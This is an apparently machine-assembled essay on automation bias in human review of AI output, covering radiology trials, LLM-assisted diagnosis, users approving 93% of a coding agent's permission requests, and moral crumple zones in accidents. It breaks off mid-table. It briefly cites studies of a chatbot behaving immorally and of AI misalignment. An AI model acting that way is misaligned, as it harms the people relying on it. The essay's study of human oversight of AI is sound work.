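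The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Combining separate diagnoses from several people and several AI models gave the most accurate results, because people and models made different errors. Reviewers who start from the AI's answer are likely to lose some of this independence.

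### Radiologists given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether specialists resist bad advice on a task they know well. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Beside each image was a rating supposedly from an AI but actually written by the researchers. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

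| Radiologists | Correct when the "AI" was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) from RSNA, the society that published the study. When the AI's rating was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it further than the others did.

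These figures are not clinical miss rates. The AI was fictitious, and it was wrong in 30% of the later cases, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers a reason not to generalise from them directly. The figures also compare cases with good advice to cases with bad advice, so they do not show how the same radiologists would have done without advice.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, dealt with both problems by using a commercial AI tool and testing the readers without it first. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the tool's marks on the images. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers without the tool and 39%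 with it.

Eye-tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on images of cancers the tool had left unmarked. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error.

The tool's wrong marks did less harm. On 14 healthy cases it had flagged by mistake, the readers correctly cleared more with the tool than without it (39% compared with 21%). In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers, false AI findings swayed inexperienced readers most. They called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI and only 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. Experience seems to protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses, although Dratsch's results show that the protection is far from complete.

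According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the team behind the English experiment recommended that makers focus on reducing the number of cancers their AI tools miss, since readers may dismiss false marks. But more marks also slow readers down. The median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

### Doctors checking a language model's work

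Unlike mammography tools, which mark a place on an image, language models give reasons in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The doctors, all trained in AI, could consult or ignore the model's suggestions on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

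The newsletter AI-Rx reports that doctors who received the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free ones. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the first group scored about 23 points lower on those cases. Both groups had AI suggestions, so the trial measures the effect of bad advice, not whether doctors would have done better with none.

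Clinicians also check text that software writes on their behalf. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined visit notes that software had drafted from recorded consultations. Of the 7,545 notes, 960 had editing data. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched, though those notes may have been correct. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. The AI's accuracy is unlikely to have varied that much between them, so the difference is probably largely due to how each doctor reviews or writes.

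A better measure is the number of errors before and after review. The review *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. These errors suit a human reviewer because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. Omissions are harder to catch. If a patient mentions chest pain and the draft leaves it out, the draft still reads well, and the doctor will notice only by remembering the conversation. In a simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, which would add up to 90 minutes for 20 patients.

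### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence for people and AI working together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to AI-supported screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that AI-supported screening detected 338 cancers and standard screening detected 262. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support.

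Extra detections could include harmless cancers, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That difference could be chance, but the results ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set. AI-supported screening missed 19.5% of cancers and standard screening missed 26.2%.

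The division of work explains much of this. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, broke down the results for the AI-supported half of the first 80,000 women:

| AI risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
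| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

Nobody in this arrangement sat approving the AI's verdicts. The radiologists read the images themselves, so they had the original evidence, as the hotline workers did. The AI also marked suspicious spots on images scoring 8 or more, but readers first read the image without these marks. (Green and Chen's participants also did better when they made their own estimate first.)

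The radiologists did see the risk score from the start. As the signal-detection example showed, people need more evidence to object when they expect few errors. The trial deliberately used this tendency so that a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm over a healthy woman, and a high score would make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. Looking for cancer is also a very different job when they expect it in one image in 14 rather than one in 5,000.

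The radiologists often overruled the AI. It labelled the top 1.2% of examinations "extra high risk", and radiologists were instructed to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. In Lång and colleagues' earlier analysis, 136 of the 490 women with this label had a cancer that screening detected. Recalling all 490 would therefore have been a false alarm in up to 72% of cases, so a well-informed radiologist had plenty of room to improve on the AI.

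MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI, so it measured how well the AI made up for human errors, not what share of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. ScreenTrustCAD, another trial in the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, comes closer to measuring that share. One radiologist plus AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone detected 2% fewer. The radiologist's contribution was therefore small and could have been due to chance.

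The results of the English experiment and MASAI are compatible. Suppose a tool marks 80 of 100 cancers. Readers working alone find 71. With the tool, they find 90% of the marked cancers, which is 72, and 39% of the 20 unmarked ones, which is about 8. The total rises from 71 to 80, although the readers have become much worse at catching what the tool misses. A hospital should buy the tool, but its safety analysis shouldn't assume that readers will catch 71% of the cancers the tool misses, the rate they achieved alone.

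MASAI's radiologists were also mostly experienced, and all worked at one centre. Lång and colleagues warned that reliance on the AI could grow if people come to see it as safe. Future radiologists may get less practice at reading without it.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica described how Cigna, a large American health insurer, reviewed claims in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna's software, PxDx, compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures the company accepted for that diagnosis. It passed mismatches to a company doctor, who could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

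At that speed, all 300,000 rejections took about 100 hours of doctors' time. The radiologists in the English experiment took 25 seconds to read a mammogram with no marks, about 20 times as long as the doctors spent on each rejection. Review times can show that a reviewer did not read the file, although they cannot prove that a reviewer was careful.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software only matched codes for common, low-cost procedures, involved no AI, and helped to pay doctors faster. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. The last point is true, but patients could still be left with the bill.

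The company's defence has some merit, because software can apply a correct rule about codes without a doctor, and many rejections may have been right. But in that case the doctor's signature adds nothing, and a safety analyst should not count it as a barrier. If the rule sometimes rejects necessary tests, the doctor should notice, but 1.2 seconds is too short for that. The only remaining barrier is an appeal by the patient, and Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of patients would appeal, according to ProPublica.

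### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents have brought this kind of high-volume approval to ordinary users. A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands on a person's computer. By default, many agents ask for permission before taking a step that could do damage. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these permission requests.

This figure has the same weakness as the pharmacist's 999 approvals out of 1,000, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 would delete something important, and two users each refuse about 7% of requests. A user who refuses without reading would stop that deletion 7% of the time, while a user who reads every request might always stop it. Both would have an approval rate of about 93%, so telling them apart would require planting harmful requests.

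Many users stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving actions to watching the agent, which may be a better use of their attention, but the agent no longer waits for their approval before acting.

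One remedy is to ask for permission less often. In 2025 Anthropic said that restricting the agent to certain folders and network connections had reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal use. Such restrictions are engineering controls, which safety specialists rank above human vigilance. Kasneci and Kasneci propose sorting actions by risk. Low-risk actions would go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need confirmation from a person who is shown the evidence, and high-risk ones would also need independent verification.

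Users also have to judge the code that an agent or assistant writes. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. The study used an early assistant, and today's tools make different mistakes, but the participants' misplaced confidence resembles that of a reviewer who reports having checked.

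In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers working on large projects they had contributed to for years accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 93%, because a suggestion to add code to a mature project has to meet a higher standard than a request to run a routine command. But it does show that people reject a lot of AI output when they understand the work and expect to maintain the result.

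Even paid reviewers miss many errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model to criticise code written by other models. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human reviewers had rated flawless. The critic sometimes reported problems that did not exist, but contractors working with it did so less often than the critic alone and caught about as many bugs.

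## The moral crumple zone

When a reviewer misses an error and somebody gets hurt, the reviewer's name is often the one on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studies who tends to be held responsible in such cases. She began with the history of autopilot and cruise control. *The Contradictory History of Accountability in Automated Aviation* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) found that people kept holding humans responsible even as machines took over their work. Elish's 2019 paper on moral crumple zones turned this finding into a general argument.

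A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, and the technology appears sound.

Her explanation is that control has spread across many people and machines, but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly". Software flies an airliner for most of a trip, engineers decide what the software does, and managers decide how pilots train. Yet for decades a US regulation has made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have upheld it. She credits automation with making air travel much safer and is not arguing against it. She is writing about public blame, mainly in America, and leaves legal liability aside.

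### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped sending water to the steam generators. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes while cooling water drained out.

According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed, but the light on the panel showed only that the electric power holding it open had gone off. With no gauge for the water level over the core, the operators judged it by the level in a tank called the pressurizer, which kept rising although the reactor was losing water. They had been trained never to let the system fill up completely, so less than five minutes into the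 accident they shut down one emergency pump and throttled the other. About a minute later, steam forming in the reactor began to push more water into the tank, so its level still looked reassuring. More than a third of the core later melted.

Two lights showed the position of the backup valves that a worker had left closed, so Elish is wrong to write that no indicator did. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The valves stayed closed for eight minutes, which added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome.

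Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". In May, an Associated Press story said that the operators had unintentionally made a small accident serious because they did not understand the reactor's condition. It mentioned only in its closing lines that control rooms are often badly designed. In a 1999 television documentary, a journalist still argued that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

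That is true, but Elish objects that it leaves out the people who chose the instruments and the managers who kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe and had workers cut corners when testing the valves.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The A330's computers normally override any pilot input that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. If the computers lose data they need, they switch to a mode called alternate law, which lacks this protection.

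The final report by BEA, the French accident investigator, gives the sequence:

- At 2:10:05, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the speed readings became wrong. The autopilot disconnected and the plane went into alternate law.
- The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed and slowed. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds.
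- At 2:10:51 a stall warning began, and it sounded for 54 seconds without a break. The co-pilot kept pulling up, although the way out of a stall is to lower the nose.
- At about 2:11:42 the captain returned to the cockpit. The angle was now above 40 degrees, so extreme that the computer rejected the readings, and the warning stopped.
- At 2:14:28 the plane hit the sea.

When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Raising the nose silenced it. Elish adds that neither co-pilot could feel through the control stick what the other was doing.

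Under the certification rules, she writes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and this one did. Nobody certifies how the pilot, the software and the aircraft work together, and the accident arose in that interaction. Because the autopilot worked correctly by definition, only the pilot can be found to have failed. In the terms of a safety analysis, the rules credit the pilot with handling whatever the autopilot hands back, so a pilot who fails to handle it is blamed.

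The pilots had little practice at the task. One co-pilot had 6,547 flying hours, but his 204 hours in the previous six months included only nine landings, because long flights consist mostly of monitoring. Elish contrasts his position with the promise in a 1986 newspaper article that the Airbus A320's computers would protect everyone from the pilot's "dumb moves".

### Why nobody blamed the Therac-25 operator

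Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes one in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she wanted "e" for electrons and quickly corrected it. The software missed corrections made that fast, so it set one part of the machine for the old beam and another for the new one.

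The machine stopped and the screen showed "Malfunction 54", with 6 units delivered out of the 202 the operator had requested. She pressed the key to continue, as she normally did. The prescription was for 180 rads, and the patient had probably received between 16,500 and 25,000. (Elish writes that the machine released a low dose, but that was only the dose it displayed.) The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The man died five months later.

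The operator had good reason to continue. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, such stops were common, and one clinic averaged 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that her instructors had led her to think overdosing a patient was virtually impossible. Three weeks after the first Tyler accident, the Tyler operator saw the same message again, and a second patient died. She remembered exactly what she had typed, which allowed the hospital's physicist to reproduce the fault. When the *New York Times* reported on the Tyler overdoses that June, it attributed them to a computer mistake in its headline.

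From the comparison, Elish draws three features that make a moral crumple zone more likely:

- The accident becomes public suddenly. The Therac-25 story came out slowly, after months of inquiry had already put the fault with the manufacturer.
- The operator visibly faces a failing system and seems to have a chance to save it. The Therac-25 operator could not tell that anything was wrong, except from patients who said they were in pain.
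- The system performed as designed, so no defect competes with the operator as an explanation.

Three cases cannot show which feature matters. The last feature also fits loosely, since a valve jammed at Three Mile Island and probes iced up on Flight 447. A simpler explanation may be that someone could reproduce the Therac-25's failure on demand. Before the physicist did so, the manufacturer's engineers had run the machine for a day, found nothing, and suggested that the patient had suffered an electric shock.

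The person in the crumple zone does not have to work for the company. When Google was testing self-driving cars between 2015 and 2017, it blamed other drivers for nearly all of the cars' accidents. Many were rear-end collisions, and Elish suspects that the cars drove more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected.

### Scapegoats, sponges, gaps and shields

A scapegoat takes the blame because somebody wants to divert it, and may have had nothing to do with the harm. A moral crumple zone can form without that intention, around someone who did contribute. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) therefore says the metaphor isn't just about scapegoating. Three Mile Island probably fits both descriptions. The plant's managers hid the extent of the damage at first, and their press releases, along with those of the governor and the regulator, contributed to the stories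 about human error, which looks like scapegoating. But the operators really had cut the flow of cooling water, and a reporter with no motive to protect the plant could easily have written the same story.

Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* uses the term "liability sponge" for drivers who take the legal consequences of what a car's software does. A person can be a moral crumple zone without being a liability sponge. The pilots of Flight 447 took public blame but no liability, because they died and nobody could collect damages from them. Air France paid the families €17,500 per victim in 2009. The reverse can also happen, for instance when a nurse's insurer settles a claim over a faulty pump and no newspaper reports it.

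In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Its makers cannot predict what it will do and its users cannot steer it, so nobody has the knowledge and control that fair blame requires. Schwarz's *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026) describes the gap as still open for autonomous weapons despite a large literature. A moral crumple zone forms when someone is blamed who does not deserve it, whether or not anyone else does. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on rescue teams that use drone swarms, illustrates the gap with a missed casualty for whom no designer, operator or commander can answer, and the crumple zone with an operator who is blamed for approving a triage category they had no means to check. The two could also occur together, if a swarm missed a casualty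 because of something it learned and an inquiry faulted the operator who approved the search area. Three Mile Island had no such gap, because investigators could name those responsible, but the operators still became a crumple zone.

People can also use a machine to avoid blame. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) warns against "ethics sinks", in which no human ends up responsible for a decision. In Cigna's claim reviews, which took 1.2 seconds each, blame could shift either way. A doctor asked about a rejection could point to the software that flagged the claim, and the company could point to the doctor who signed the rejection. Which excuse succeeds depends on who is asking, so the same arrangement can shield the doctor in one case and make them a moral crumple zone in another.

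### Three objections

Some operators are at fault. Five of the six events that the BEA lists as leading to the crash of Flight 447 concern what the crew did or failed to do. Under an emergency procedure at Three Mile Island, a drain-pipe temperature of 200°F meant an open relief valve. The recorded temperature reached 285°F, but the operators attributed it to a known small leak and leftover heat.

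Elish acknowledges that the operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse. But her definition depends on "limited control", which almost everyone in a large organisation has. Without a stricter condition, any employee who makes a mistake while working with a computer could claim to be in a moral crumple zone.

A related objection is that the concept describes where blame lands but not how much of it is deserved. Calling blame "misattributed" implies a correct amount, and Elish offers no way to find it. At Three Mile Island, the accident would probably have stayed minor, or never started, if the utility had fixed a leak in the equipment that purifies the feedwater, which had already caused trouble at least twice. The same is true if the reactor's supplier had acted on a warning from one of its engineers, if the operators had closed a backup valve, or if they had left the pumps on.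 Each of these failures was necessary to the outcome, so causation alone cannot show how to divide the blame among them.

The last objection is that accident reports often do name the organisation. Elish quotes *The Need For Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, as saying that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. In the next sentence, which she leaves out, the Commission says it found problems with the operators, the management and the regulator. It traced the operators' errors to poor training, confusing procedures, a control room where more than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the failure to act on the engineer's warning, written 13 months earlier. The Commission blamed these failings on the utility, its suppliers and the regulator, and concluded that such an accident was "eventually inevitable".

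Courts can also come to hold companies responsible, though slowly. On May 21, 2026, a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the AF447 crash, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The court overturned a 2023 acquittal and fined each company the maximum of €225,000. Both said they would appeal. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court cited known risks, including icing of the probes and inadequate pilot training. Taken literally, "solely" overstates the companies' responsibility, given BEA's list.

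Part of Elish's answer is timing, since the headline about human error appeared two weeks after Three Mile Island and the Commission's report seven months after. But timing cannot be the whole answer. BEA published its report on Flight 447 on July 5, 2012, with 41 recommendations on matters such as certification, training and cockpit design, and CNN's headline that day was that the pilots had failed to react swiftly. The objection does narrow her claim, because the evidence supports a tendency in early news coverage and in what the public remembers but is much weaker for official inquiries.

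### When blame is misplaced

A usable test for misplaced blame must set out what someone has to show. The cases suggest three conditions, any one of which can reduce the blame a person deserves.

*Limited control.* The person could not have changed the outcome, or could have done so only by breaking rules or defying a superior. Having a button to press does not by itself give someone control. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied overseers whose AI support narrowed their choices to six, four, two or one. An overseer with one option has almost no control, despite being present.

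*Limited knowledge* excuses a person who could not have known, from the information and training they had, that action was necessary. A pharmacist who never saw the child's true weight has this excuse. Ignorance that people bring on themselves doesn't count, such as when a pharmacist has switched off the weight warnings because they were annoying.

*A task people cannot do reliably.* The test is how other trained people perform in the same position. If half of them miss the same error, one person's miss reveals little about that person. Such evidence existed at Three Mile Island, because the engineer's warning was about another crew that had made the same mistake in an earlier, similar accident.

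| Operator | Control | Knowledge | Could others have done it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island | Could have left the pumps on | Panel suggested the valve was closed; no gauge for water over the core | Doubtful, as an earlier crew had made the same error |
| Flight 447 | Could have lowered the nose | Stall warning sounded, then stopped as the stall deepened | Unknown |
| Therac-25 | Could have refused to continue | Screen showed an underdose | Very unlikely, as such messages were routine |

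By these conditions, blaming the Therac-25 operator would clearly have been wrong, and the blame at Three Mile Island was largely misplaced. Flight 447 is harder to judge. The pilots had control and, for 54 seconds, a correct warning, so the verdict depends mostly on the last column.

An investigator could fill in that cell by putting other crews through the same handover in a simulator. If nine crews in ten recovered, it would be fair to blame the pilots for much of the outcome. If only three in ten did, the airline and the manufacturer had relied on a response they had no right to expect. The simulator would have to reproduce the stall and also the confusion, which Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX left out. The same experiment would show how much credit a safety analysis should have given the pilots.

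Passing the test clears the operator, but to blame a designer, manager or regulator, an investigator still has to show that they had the control and knowledge the operator lacked.

### Uses for AI since 2025

Recent writers on AI have made the concept more precise and also broadened it. In the 2025 framework for bureaucracies, people in a moral crumple zone have reason to fear punishment but no discretion, and a government office should hold people responsible only if they have both. This definition is stricter than "limited control", and an office can check whether it applies. For example, a caseworker who must always justify disagreeing with a score, but never agreeing with it, has little discretion.

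*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about AI safety research. It argues that many current methods confuse safety with better functioning and end up "laundering responsibility for safety" to front-line developers and consumers. Its examples include monitoring a model after release and making its workings easier to interpret, both of which, it argues, leave operators and users to notice danger. This criticism seems too broad for interpretability, which can also help a developer find a fault before release. It fits better where a company's main protection against a known fault is an instruction to check the output.

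*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) uses Elish's term almost backwards. It argues that a moral crumple zone forms when regulations treat an AI agent as something that decides or understands, because accountability then shifts to a subject that does not exist and firms can use the agent's apparent reasoning to deflect blame. It recommends strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for the people who configure agents. The worry is reasonable, but a crumple zone in Elish's sense requires a person who gets hurt, and an AI agent loses nothing when people blame it. Victims lose if the agent's share of the blame never reaches the company that deployed it, a possibility that *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) investigates with mock jurors.

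*Crisis Governance at the Joints* ties the concept to rubber-stamping, where a rule requires a human in the loop but the human can only approve. It proposes, among other remedies, that the system's logs record what the operator could see when making a decision, as well as the decision itself. This would make the knowledge condition much easier to check.

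## Experiments on who gets blamed

Elish studied accidents and press coverage. A newspaper story can show that people blamed an operator, but not whether they would have blamed the operator less if another person had been doing the machine's job. Psychologists can test this by writing versions of an accident that differ in one detail and showing each version to different people.

### When the driver and the car both fail

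Awad and Levine (2020) ran five online studies about imaginary crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. In some of the cars, a main driver steered while a second driver watched and could step in. Either driver could be a person or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers pooled the two ratings.

In the most important story, the main driver heads straight for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to swerve. An early version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues' *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the average ratings from the second study, which had 779 participants:

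| Who was driving | Rating of the human | Rating of the car or its maker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human alone | 76 | 36 |
| Human, with the machine as second driver | 73 | 49 |
| Machine, with the human as second driver | 70 | 60 |
| Machine alone, with the human as passenger | 33 | 76 |

Adding a human supervisor to a self-driving car lowered the rating of the car or its maker from 76 to 60. The supervisor got 70, almost as much as someone who had driven the whole way. So the supervisor did shield the machine, as Elish's metaphor suggests, but did not absorb more blame than an ordinary driver would have. (Participants rated each party separately, so a point taken off the machine did not have to land on the human.)

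When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver. In the first study, a second driver who swerved into the pedestrian for no reason received a blame rating of 87 if human and 84 if a machine.

The size of the gap between human and machine is less settled. When both failed, the human's rating was about 17 points higher in each of the first two studies. In the fourth study, 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article, and the gap was 10.7 points. The fifth study repeated the fourth with 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population, and the gap fell to 2.6 points. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so it probably comes from differences in who took part. A gap of 2.6 points is weak support for Awad and Levine's warning that juries may go too easy on carmakers.

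Their stories did not explain why the second driver failed to act. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) supplied reasons in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They recruited 250 licensed drivers, kept the 238 who passed attention checks, and gave each person one of five stories to read. In every story, a car drives itself well for a long time, meets a situation it cannot handle, and signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to, and the car crashes. In one story the driver had been watching the road closely. In the others the driver had been distracted, briefly or for longer, either by choice (looking for a podcast, reading the news) or because their mind had wandered.

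Participants rated the distracted drivers as less able to take control than the attentive one, but blamed them more. They blamed drivers about as much for daydreaming as for choosing a podcast. In the researchers' statistical model, the car's responsibility was 65 points lower than the driver's on a 100-point scale, and the manufacturer's was 56 points lower.

The claim that these drivers could not reasonably have avoided the crash rests on earlier research into how badly people take over from automation, which the participants did not see. The stories also didn't say how other drivers would have done in the same situation, so a reader may well assume that a competent driver would have coped. Many participants reasoned that the driver had accepted the duty to supervise by choosing to use such a car. Still, participants were no more lenient when the driver's mind had wandered, which nobody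 chooses and which dull supervision encourages. More than half of the 250 participants had never driven a partly automated car, and Beckers and colleagues think opinions may shift as people gain experience with them.

### When nobody knows who made the mistake

Awad and Levine told participants exactly what each driver did, but the stories in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) don't show who was at fault. About 1,800 people in four studies read about a two-member team that handles bank loans and makes a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was two people for some participants and a person and an AI for others.

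Across four studies, people gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human (effect sizes of 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations). In one study, participants gave a loan officer 51 points when the teammate was human and 66 when it was an AI. The effect appeared even when participants imagined being the loan officer, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. The researchers attribute the effect to people seeing an AI as less autonomous and so assuming the person had the real discretion. They did not register their analysis plans in advance, which weakens the evidence somewhat, but all four studies found an effect in the same direction.

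In Awad and Levine's first study, by contrast, a human supervisor who failed to correct a human driver got 74 points, and one who failed to correct a machine got 73, so working with a machine did not increase the supervisor's blame. The two results are consistent if people rely on assumptions about who was in charge only when the facts do not show who erred. But the results come from different settings, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that directly varies how clear it is who erred.

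### When the machine or its maker gets more of the blame

Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which the car had no switch, steering wheel or pedals that would let the person inside override it. Participants held the car or its manufacturer responsible. The last row of the table above shows a similar result, with 76 for the machine or its maker and 33 for the passenger.

Blame also depends on who else appears in the story. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed the AI's developer most, with ratings of 78 and 82 out of 100 in two versions of the story. The human's blame rating was 50 when the story left out the developer and 36 when it included the developer, a drop that was barely statistically significant. Ratings of the AI did not change. An experiment that offers only an operator and a machine may therefore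 exaggerate how much blame the operator would get. However, participants in Beckers and colleagues' study could blame the manufacturer and still mostly chose the driver, who had a duty to supervise.

People don't seem to judge machines less harshly in general. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants judged a chatbot assistant more harshly than a human assistant for immoral behaviour, but judged the AI less harshly in a second scenario. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested. This does not contradict Awad and Levine, because comparing a machine driver with a human driver in similar crashes differs from comparing the two when they share one car.

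The same paper tests where people shift blame when they can't put it on an AI. Its 199 American participants, acting as jurors, each judged two cases in which generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a fake kidnapping call or lost data. At first they could assign fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, or the AI, and 36% blamed the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked the participants to divide it again.

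If jurors had thought of the AI as the company's product, all of its share of the blame should have gone to the company. In 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers counted, some of it went to the user or the victim. The user had prompted the AI but had no supervisory role, so this is not quite the operator Elish describes. Still, the result shows that blame can shift to a nearby person simply because the machine can no longer be blamed.

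### Doctors who follow or overrule an AI

A person may be able to use an algorithm to avoid blame, instead of being blamed for what the algorithm does. Awad and Levine mention a suspicion that judges rely on risk scores partly to reduce their own responsibility if a released defendant commits a crime. Studies of doctors suggest that this could work.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of 2,000 US adults to judge a cancer doctor whose patient came to harm. An AI had recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. After exclusions, mostly for failing comprehension checks, 1,356 people rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

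Participants rated a doctor who accepted standard advice far more reasonable than one who rejected it, 5.77 compared with 3.87, a difference of 1.14 standard deviations. But the second doctor had also given an unusual dose, so the comparison mixes two things. Holding the dose fixed shows how much the AI's agreement was worth. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians:

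| Who judged | Dose the doctor gave | AI had advised it | AI had advised the other dose | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US adults, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2020 | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
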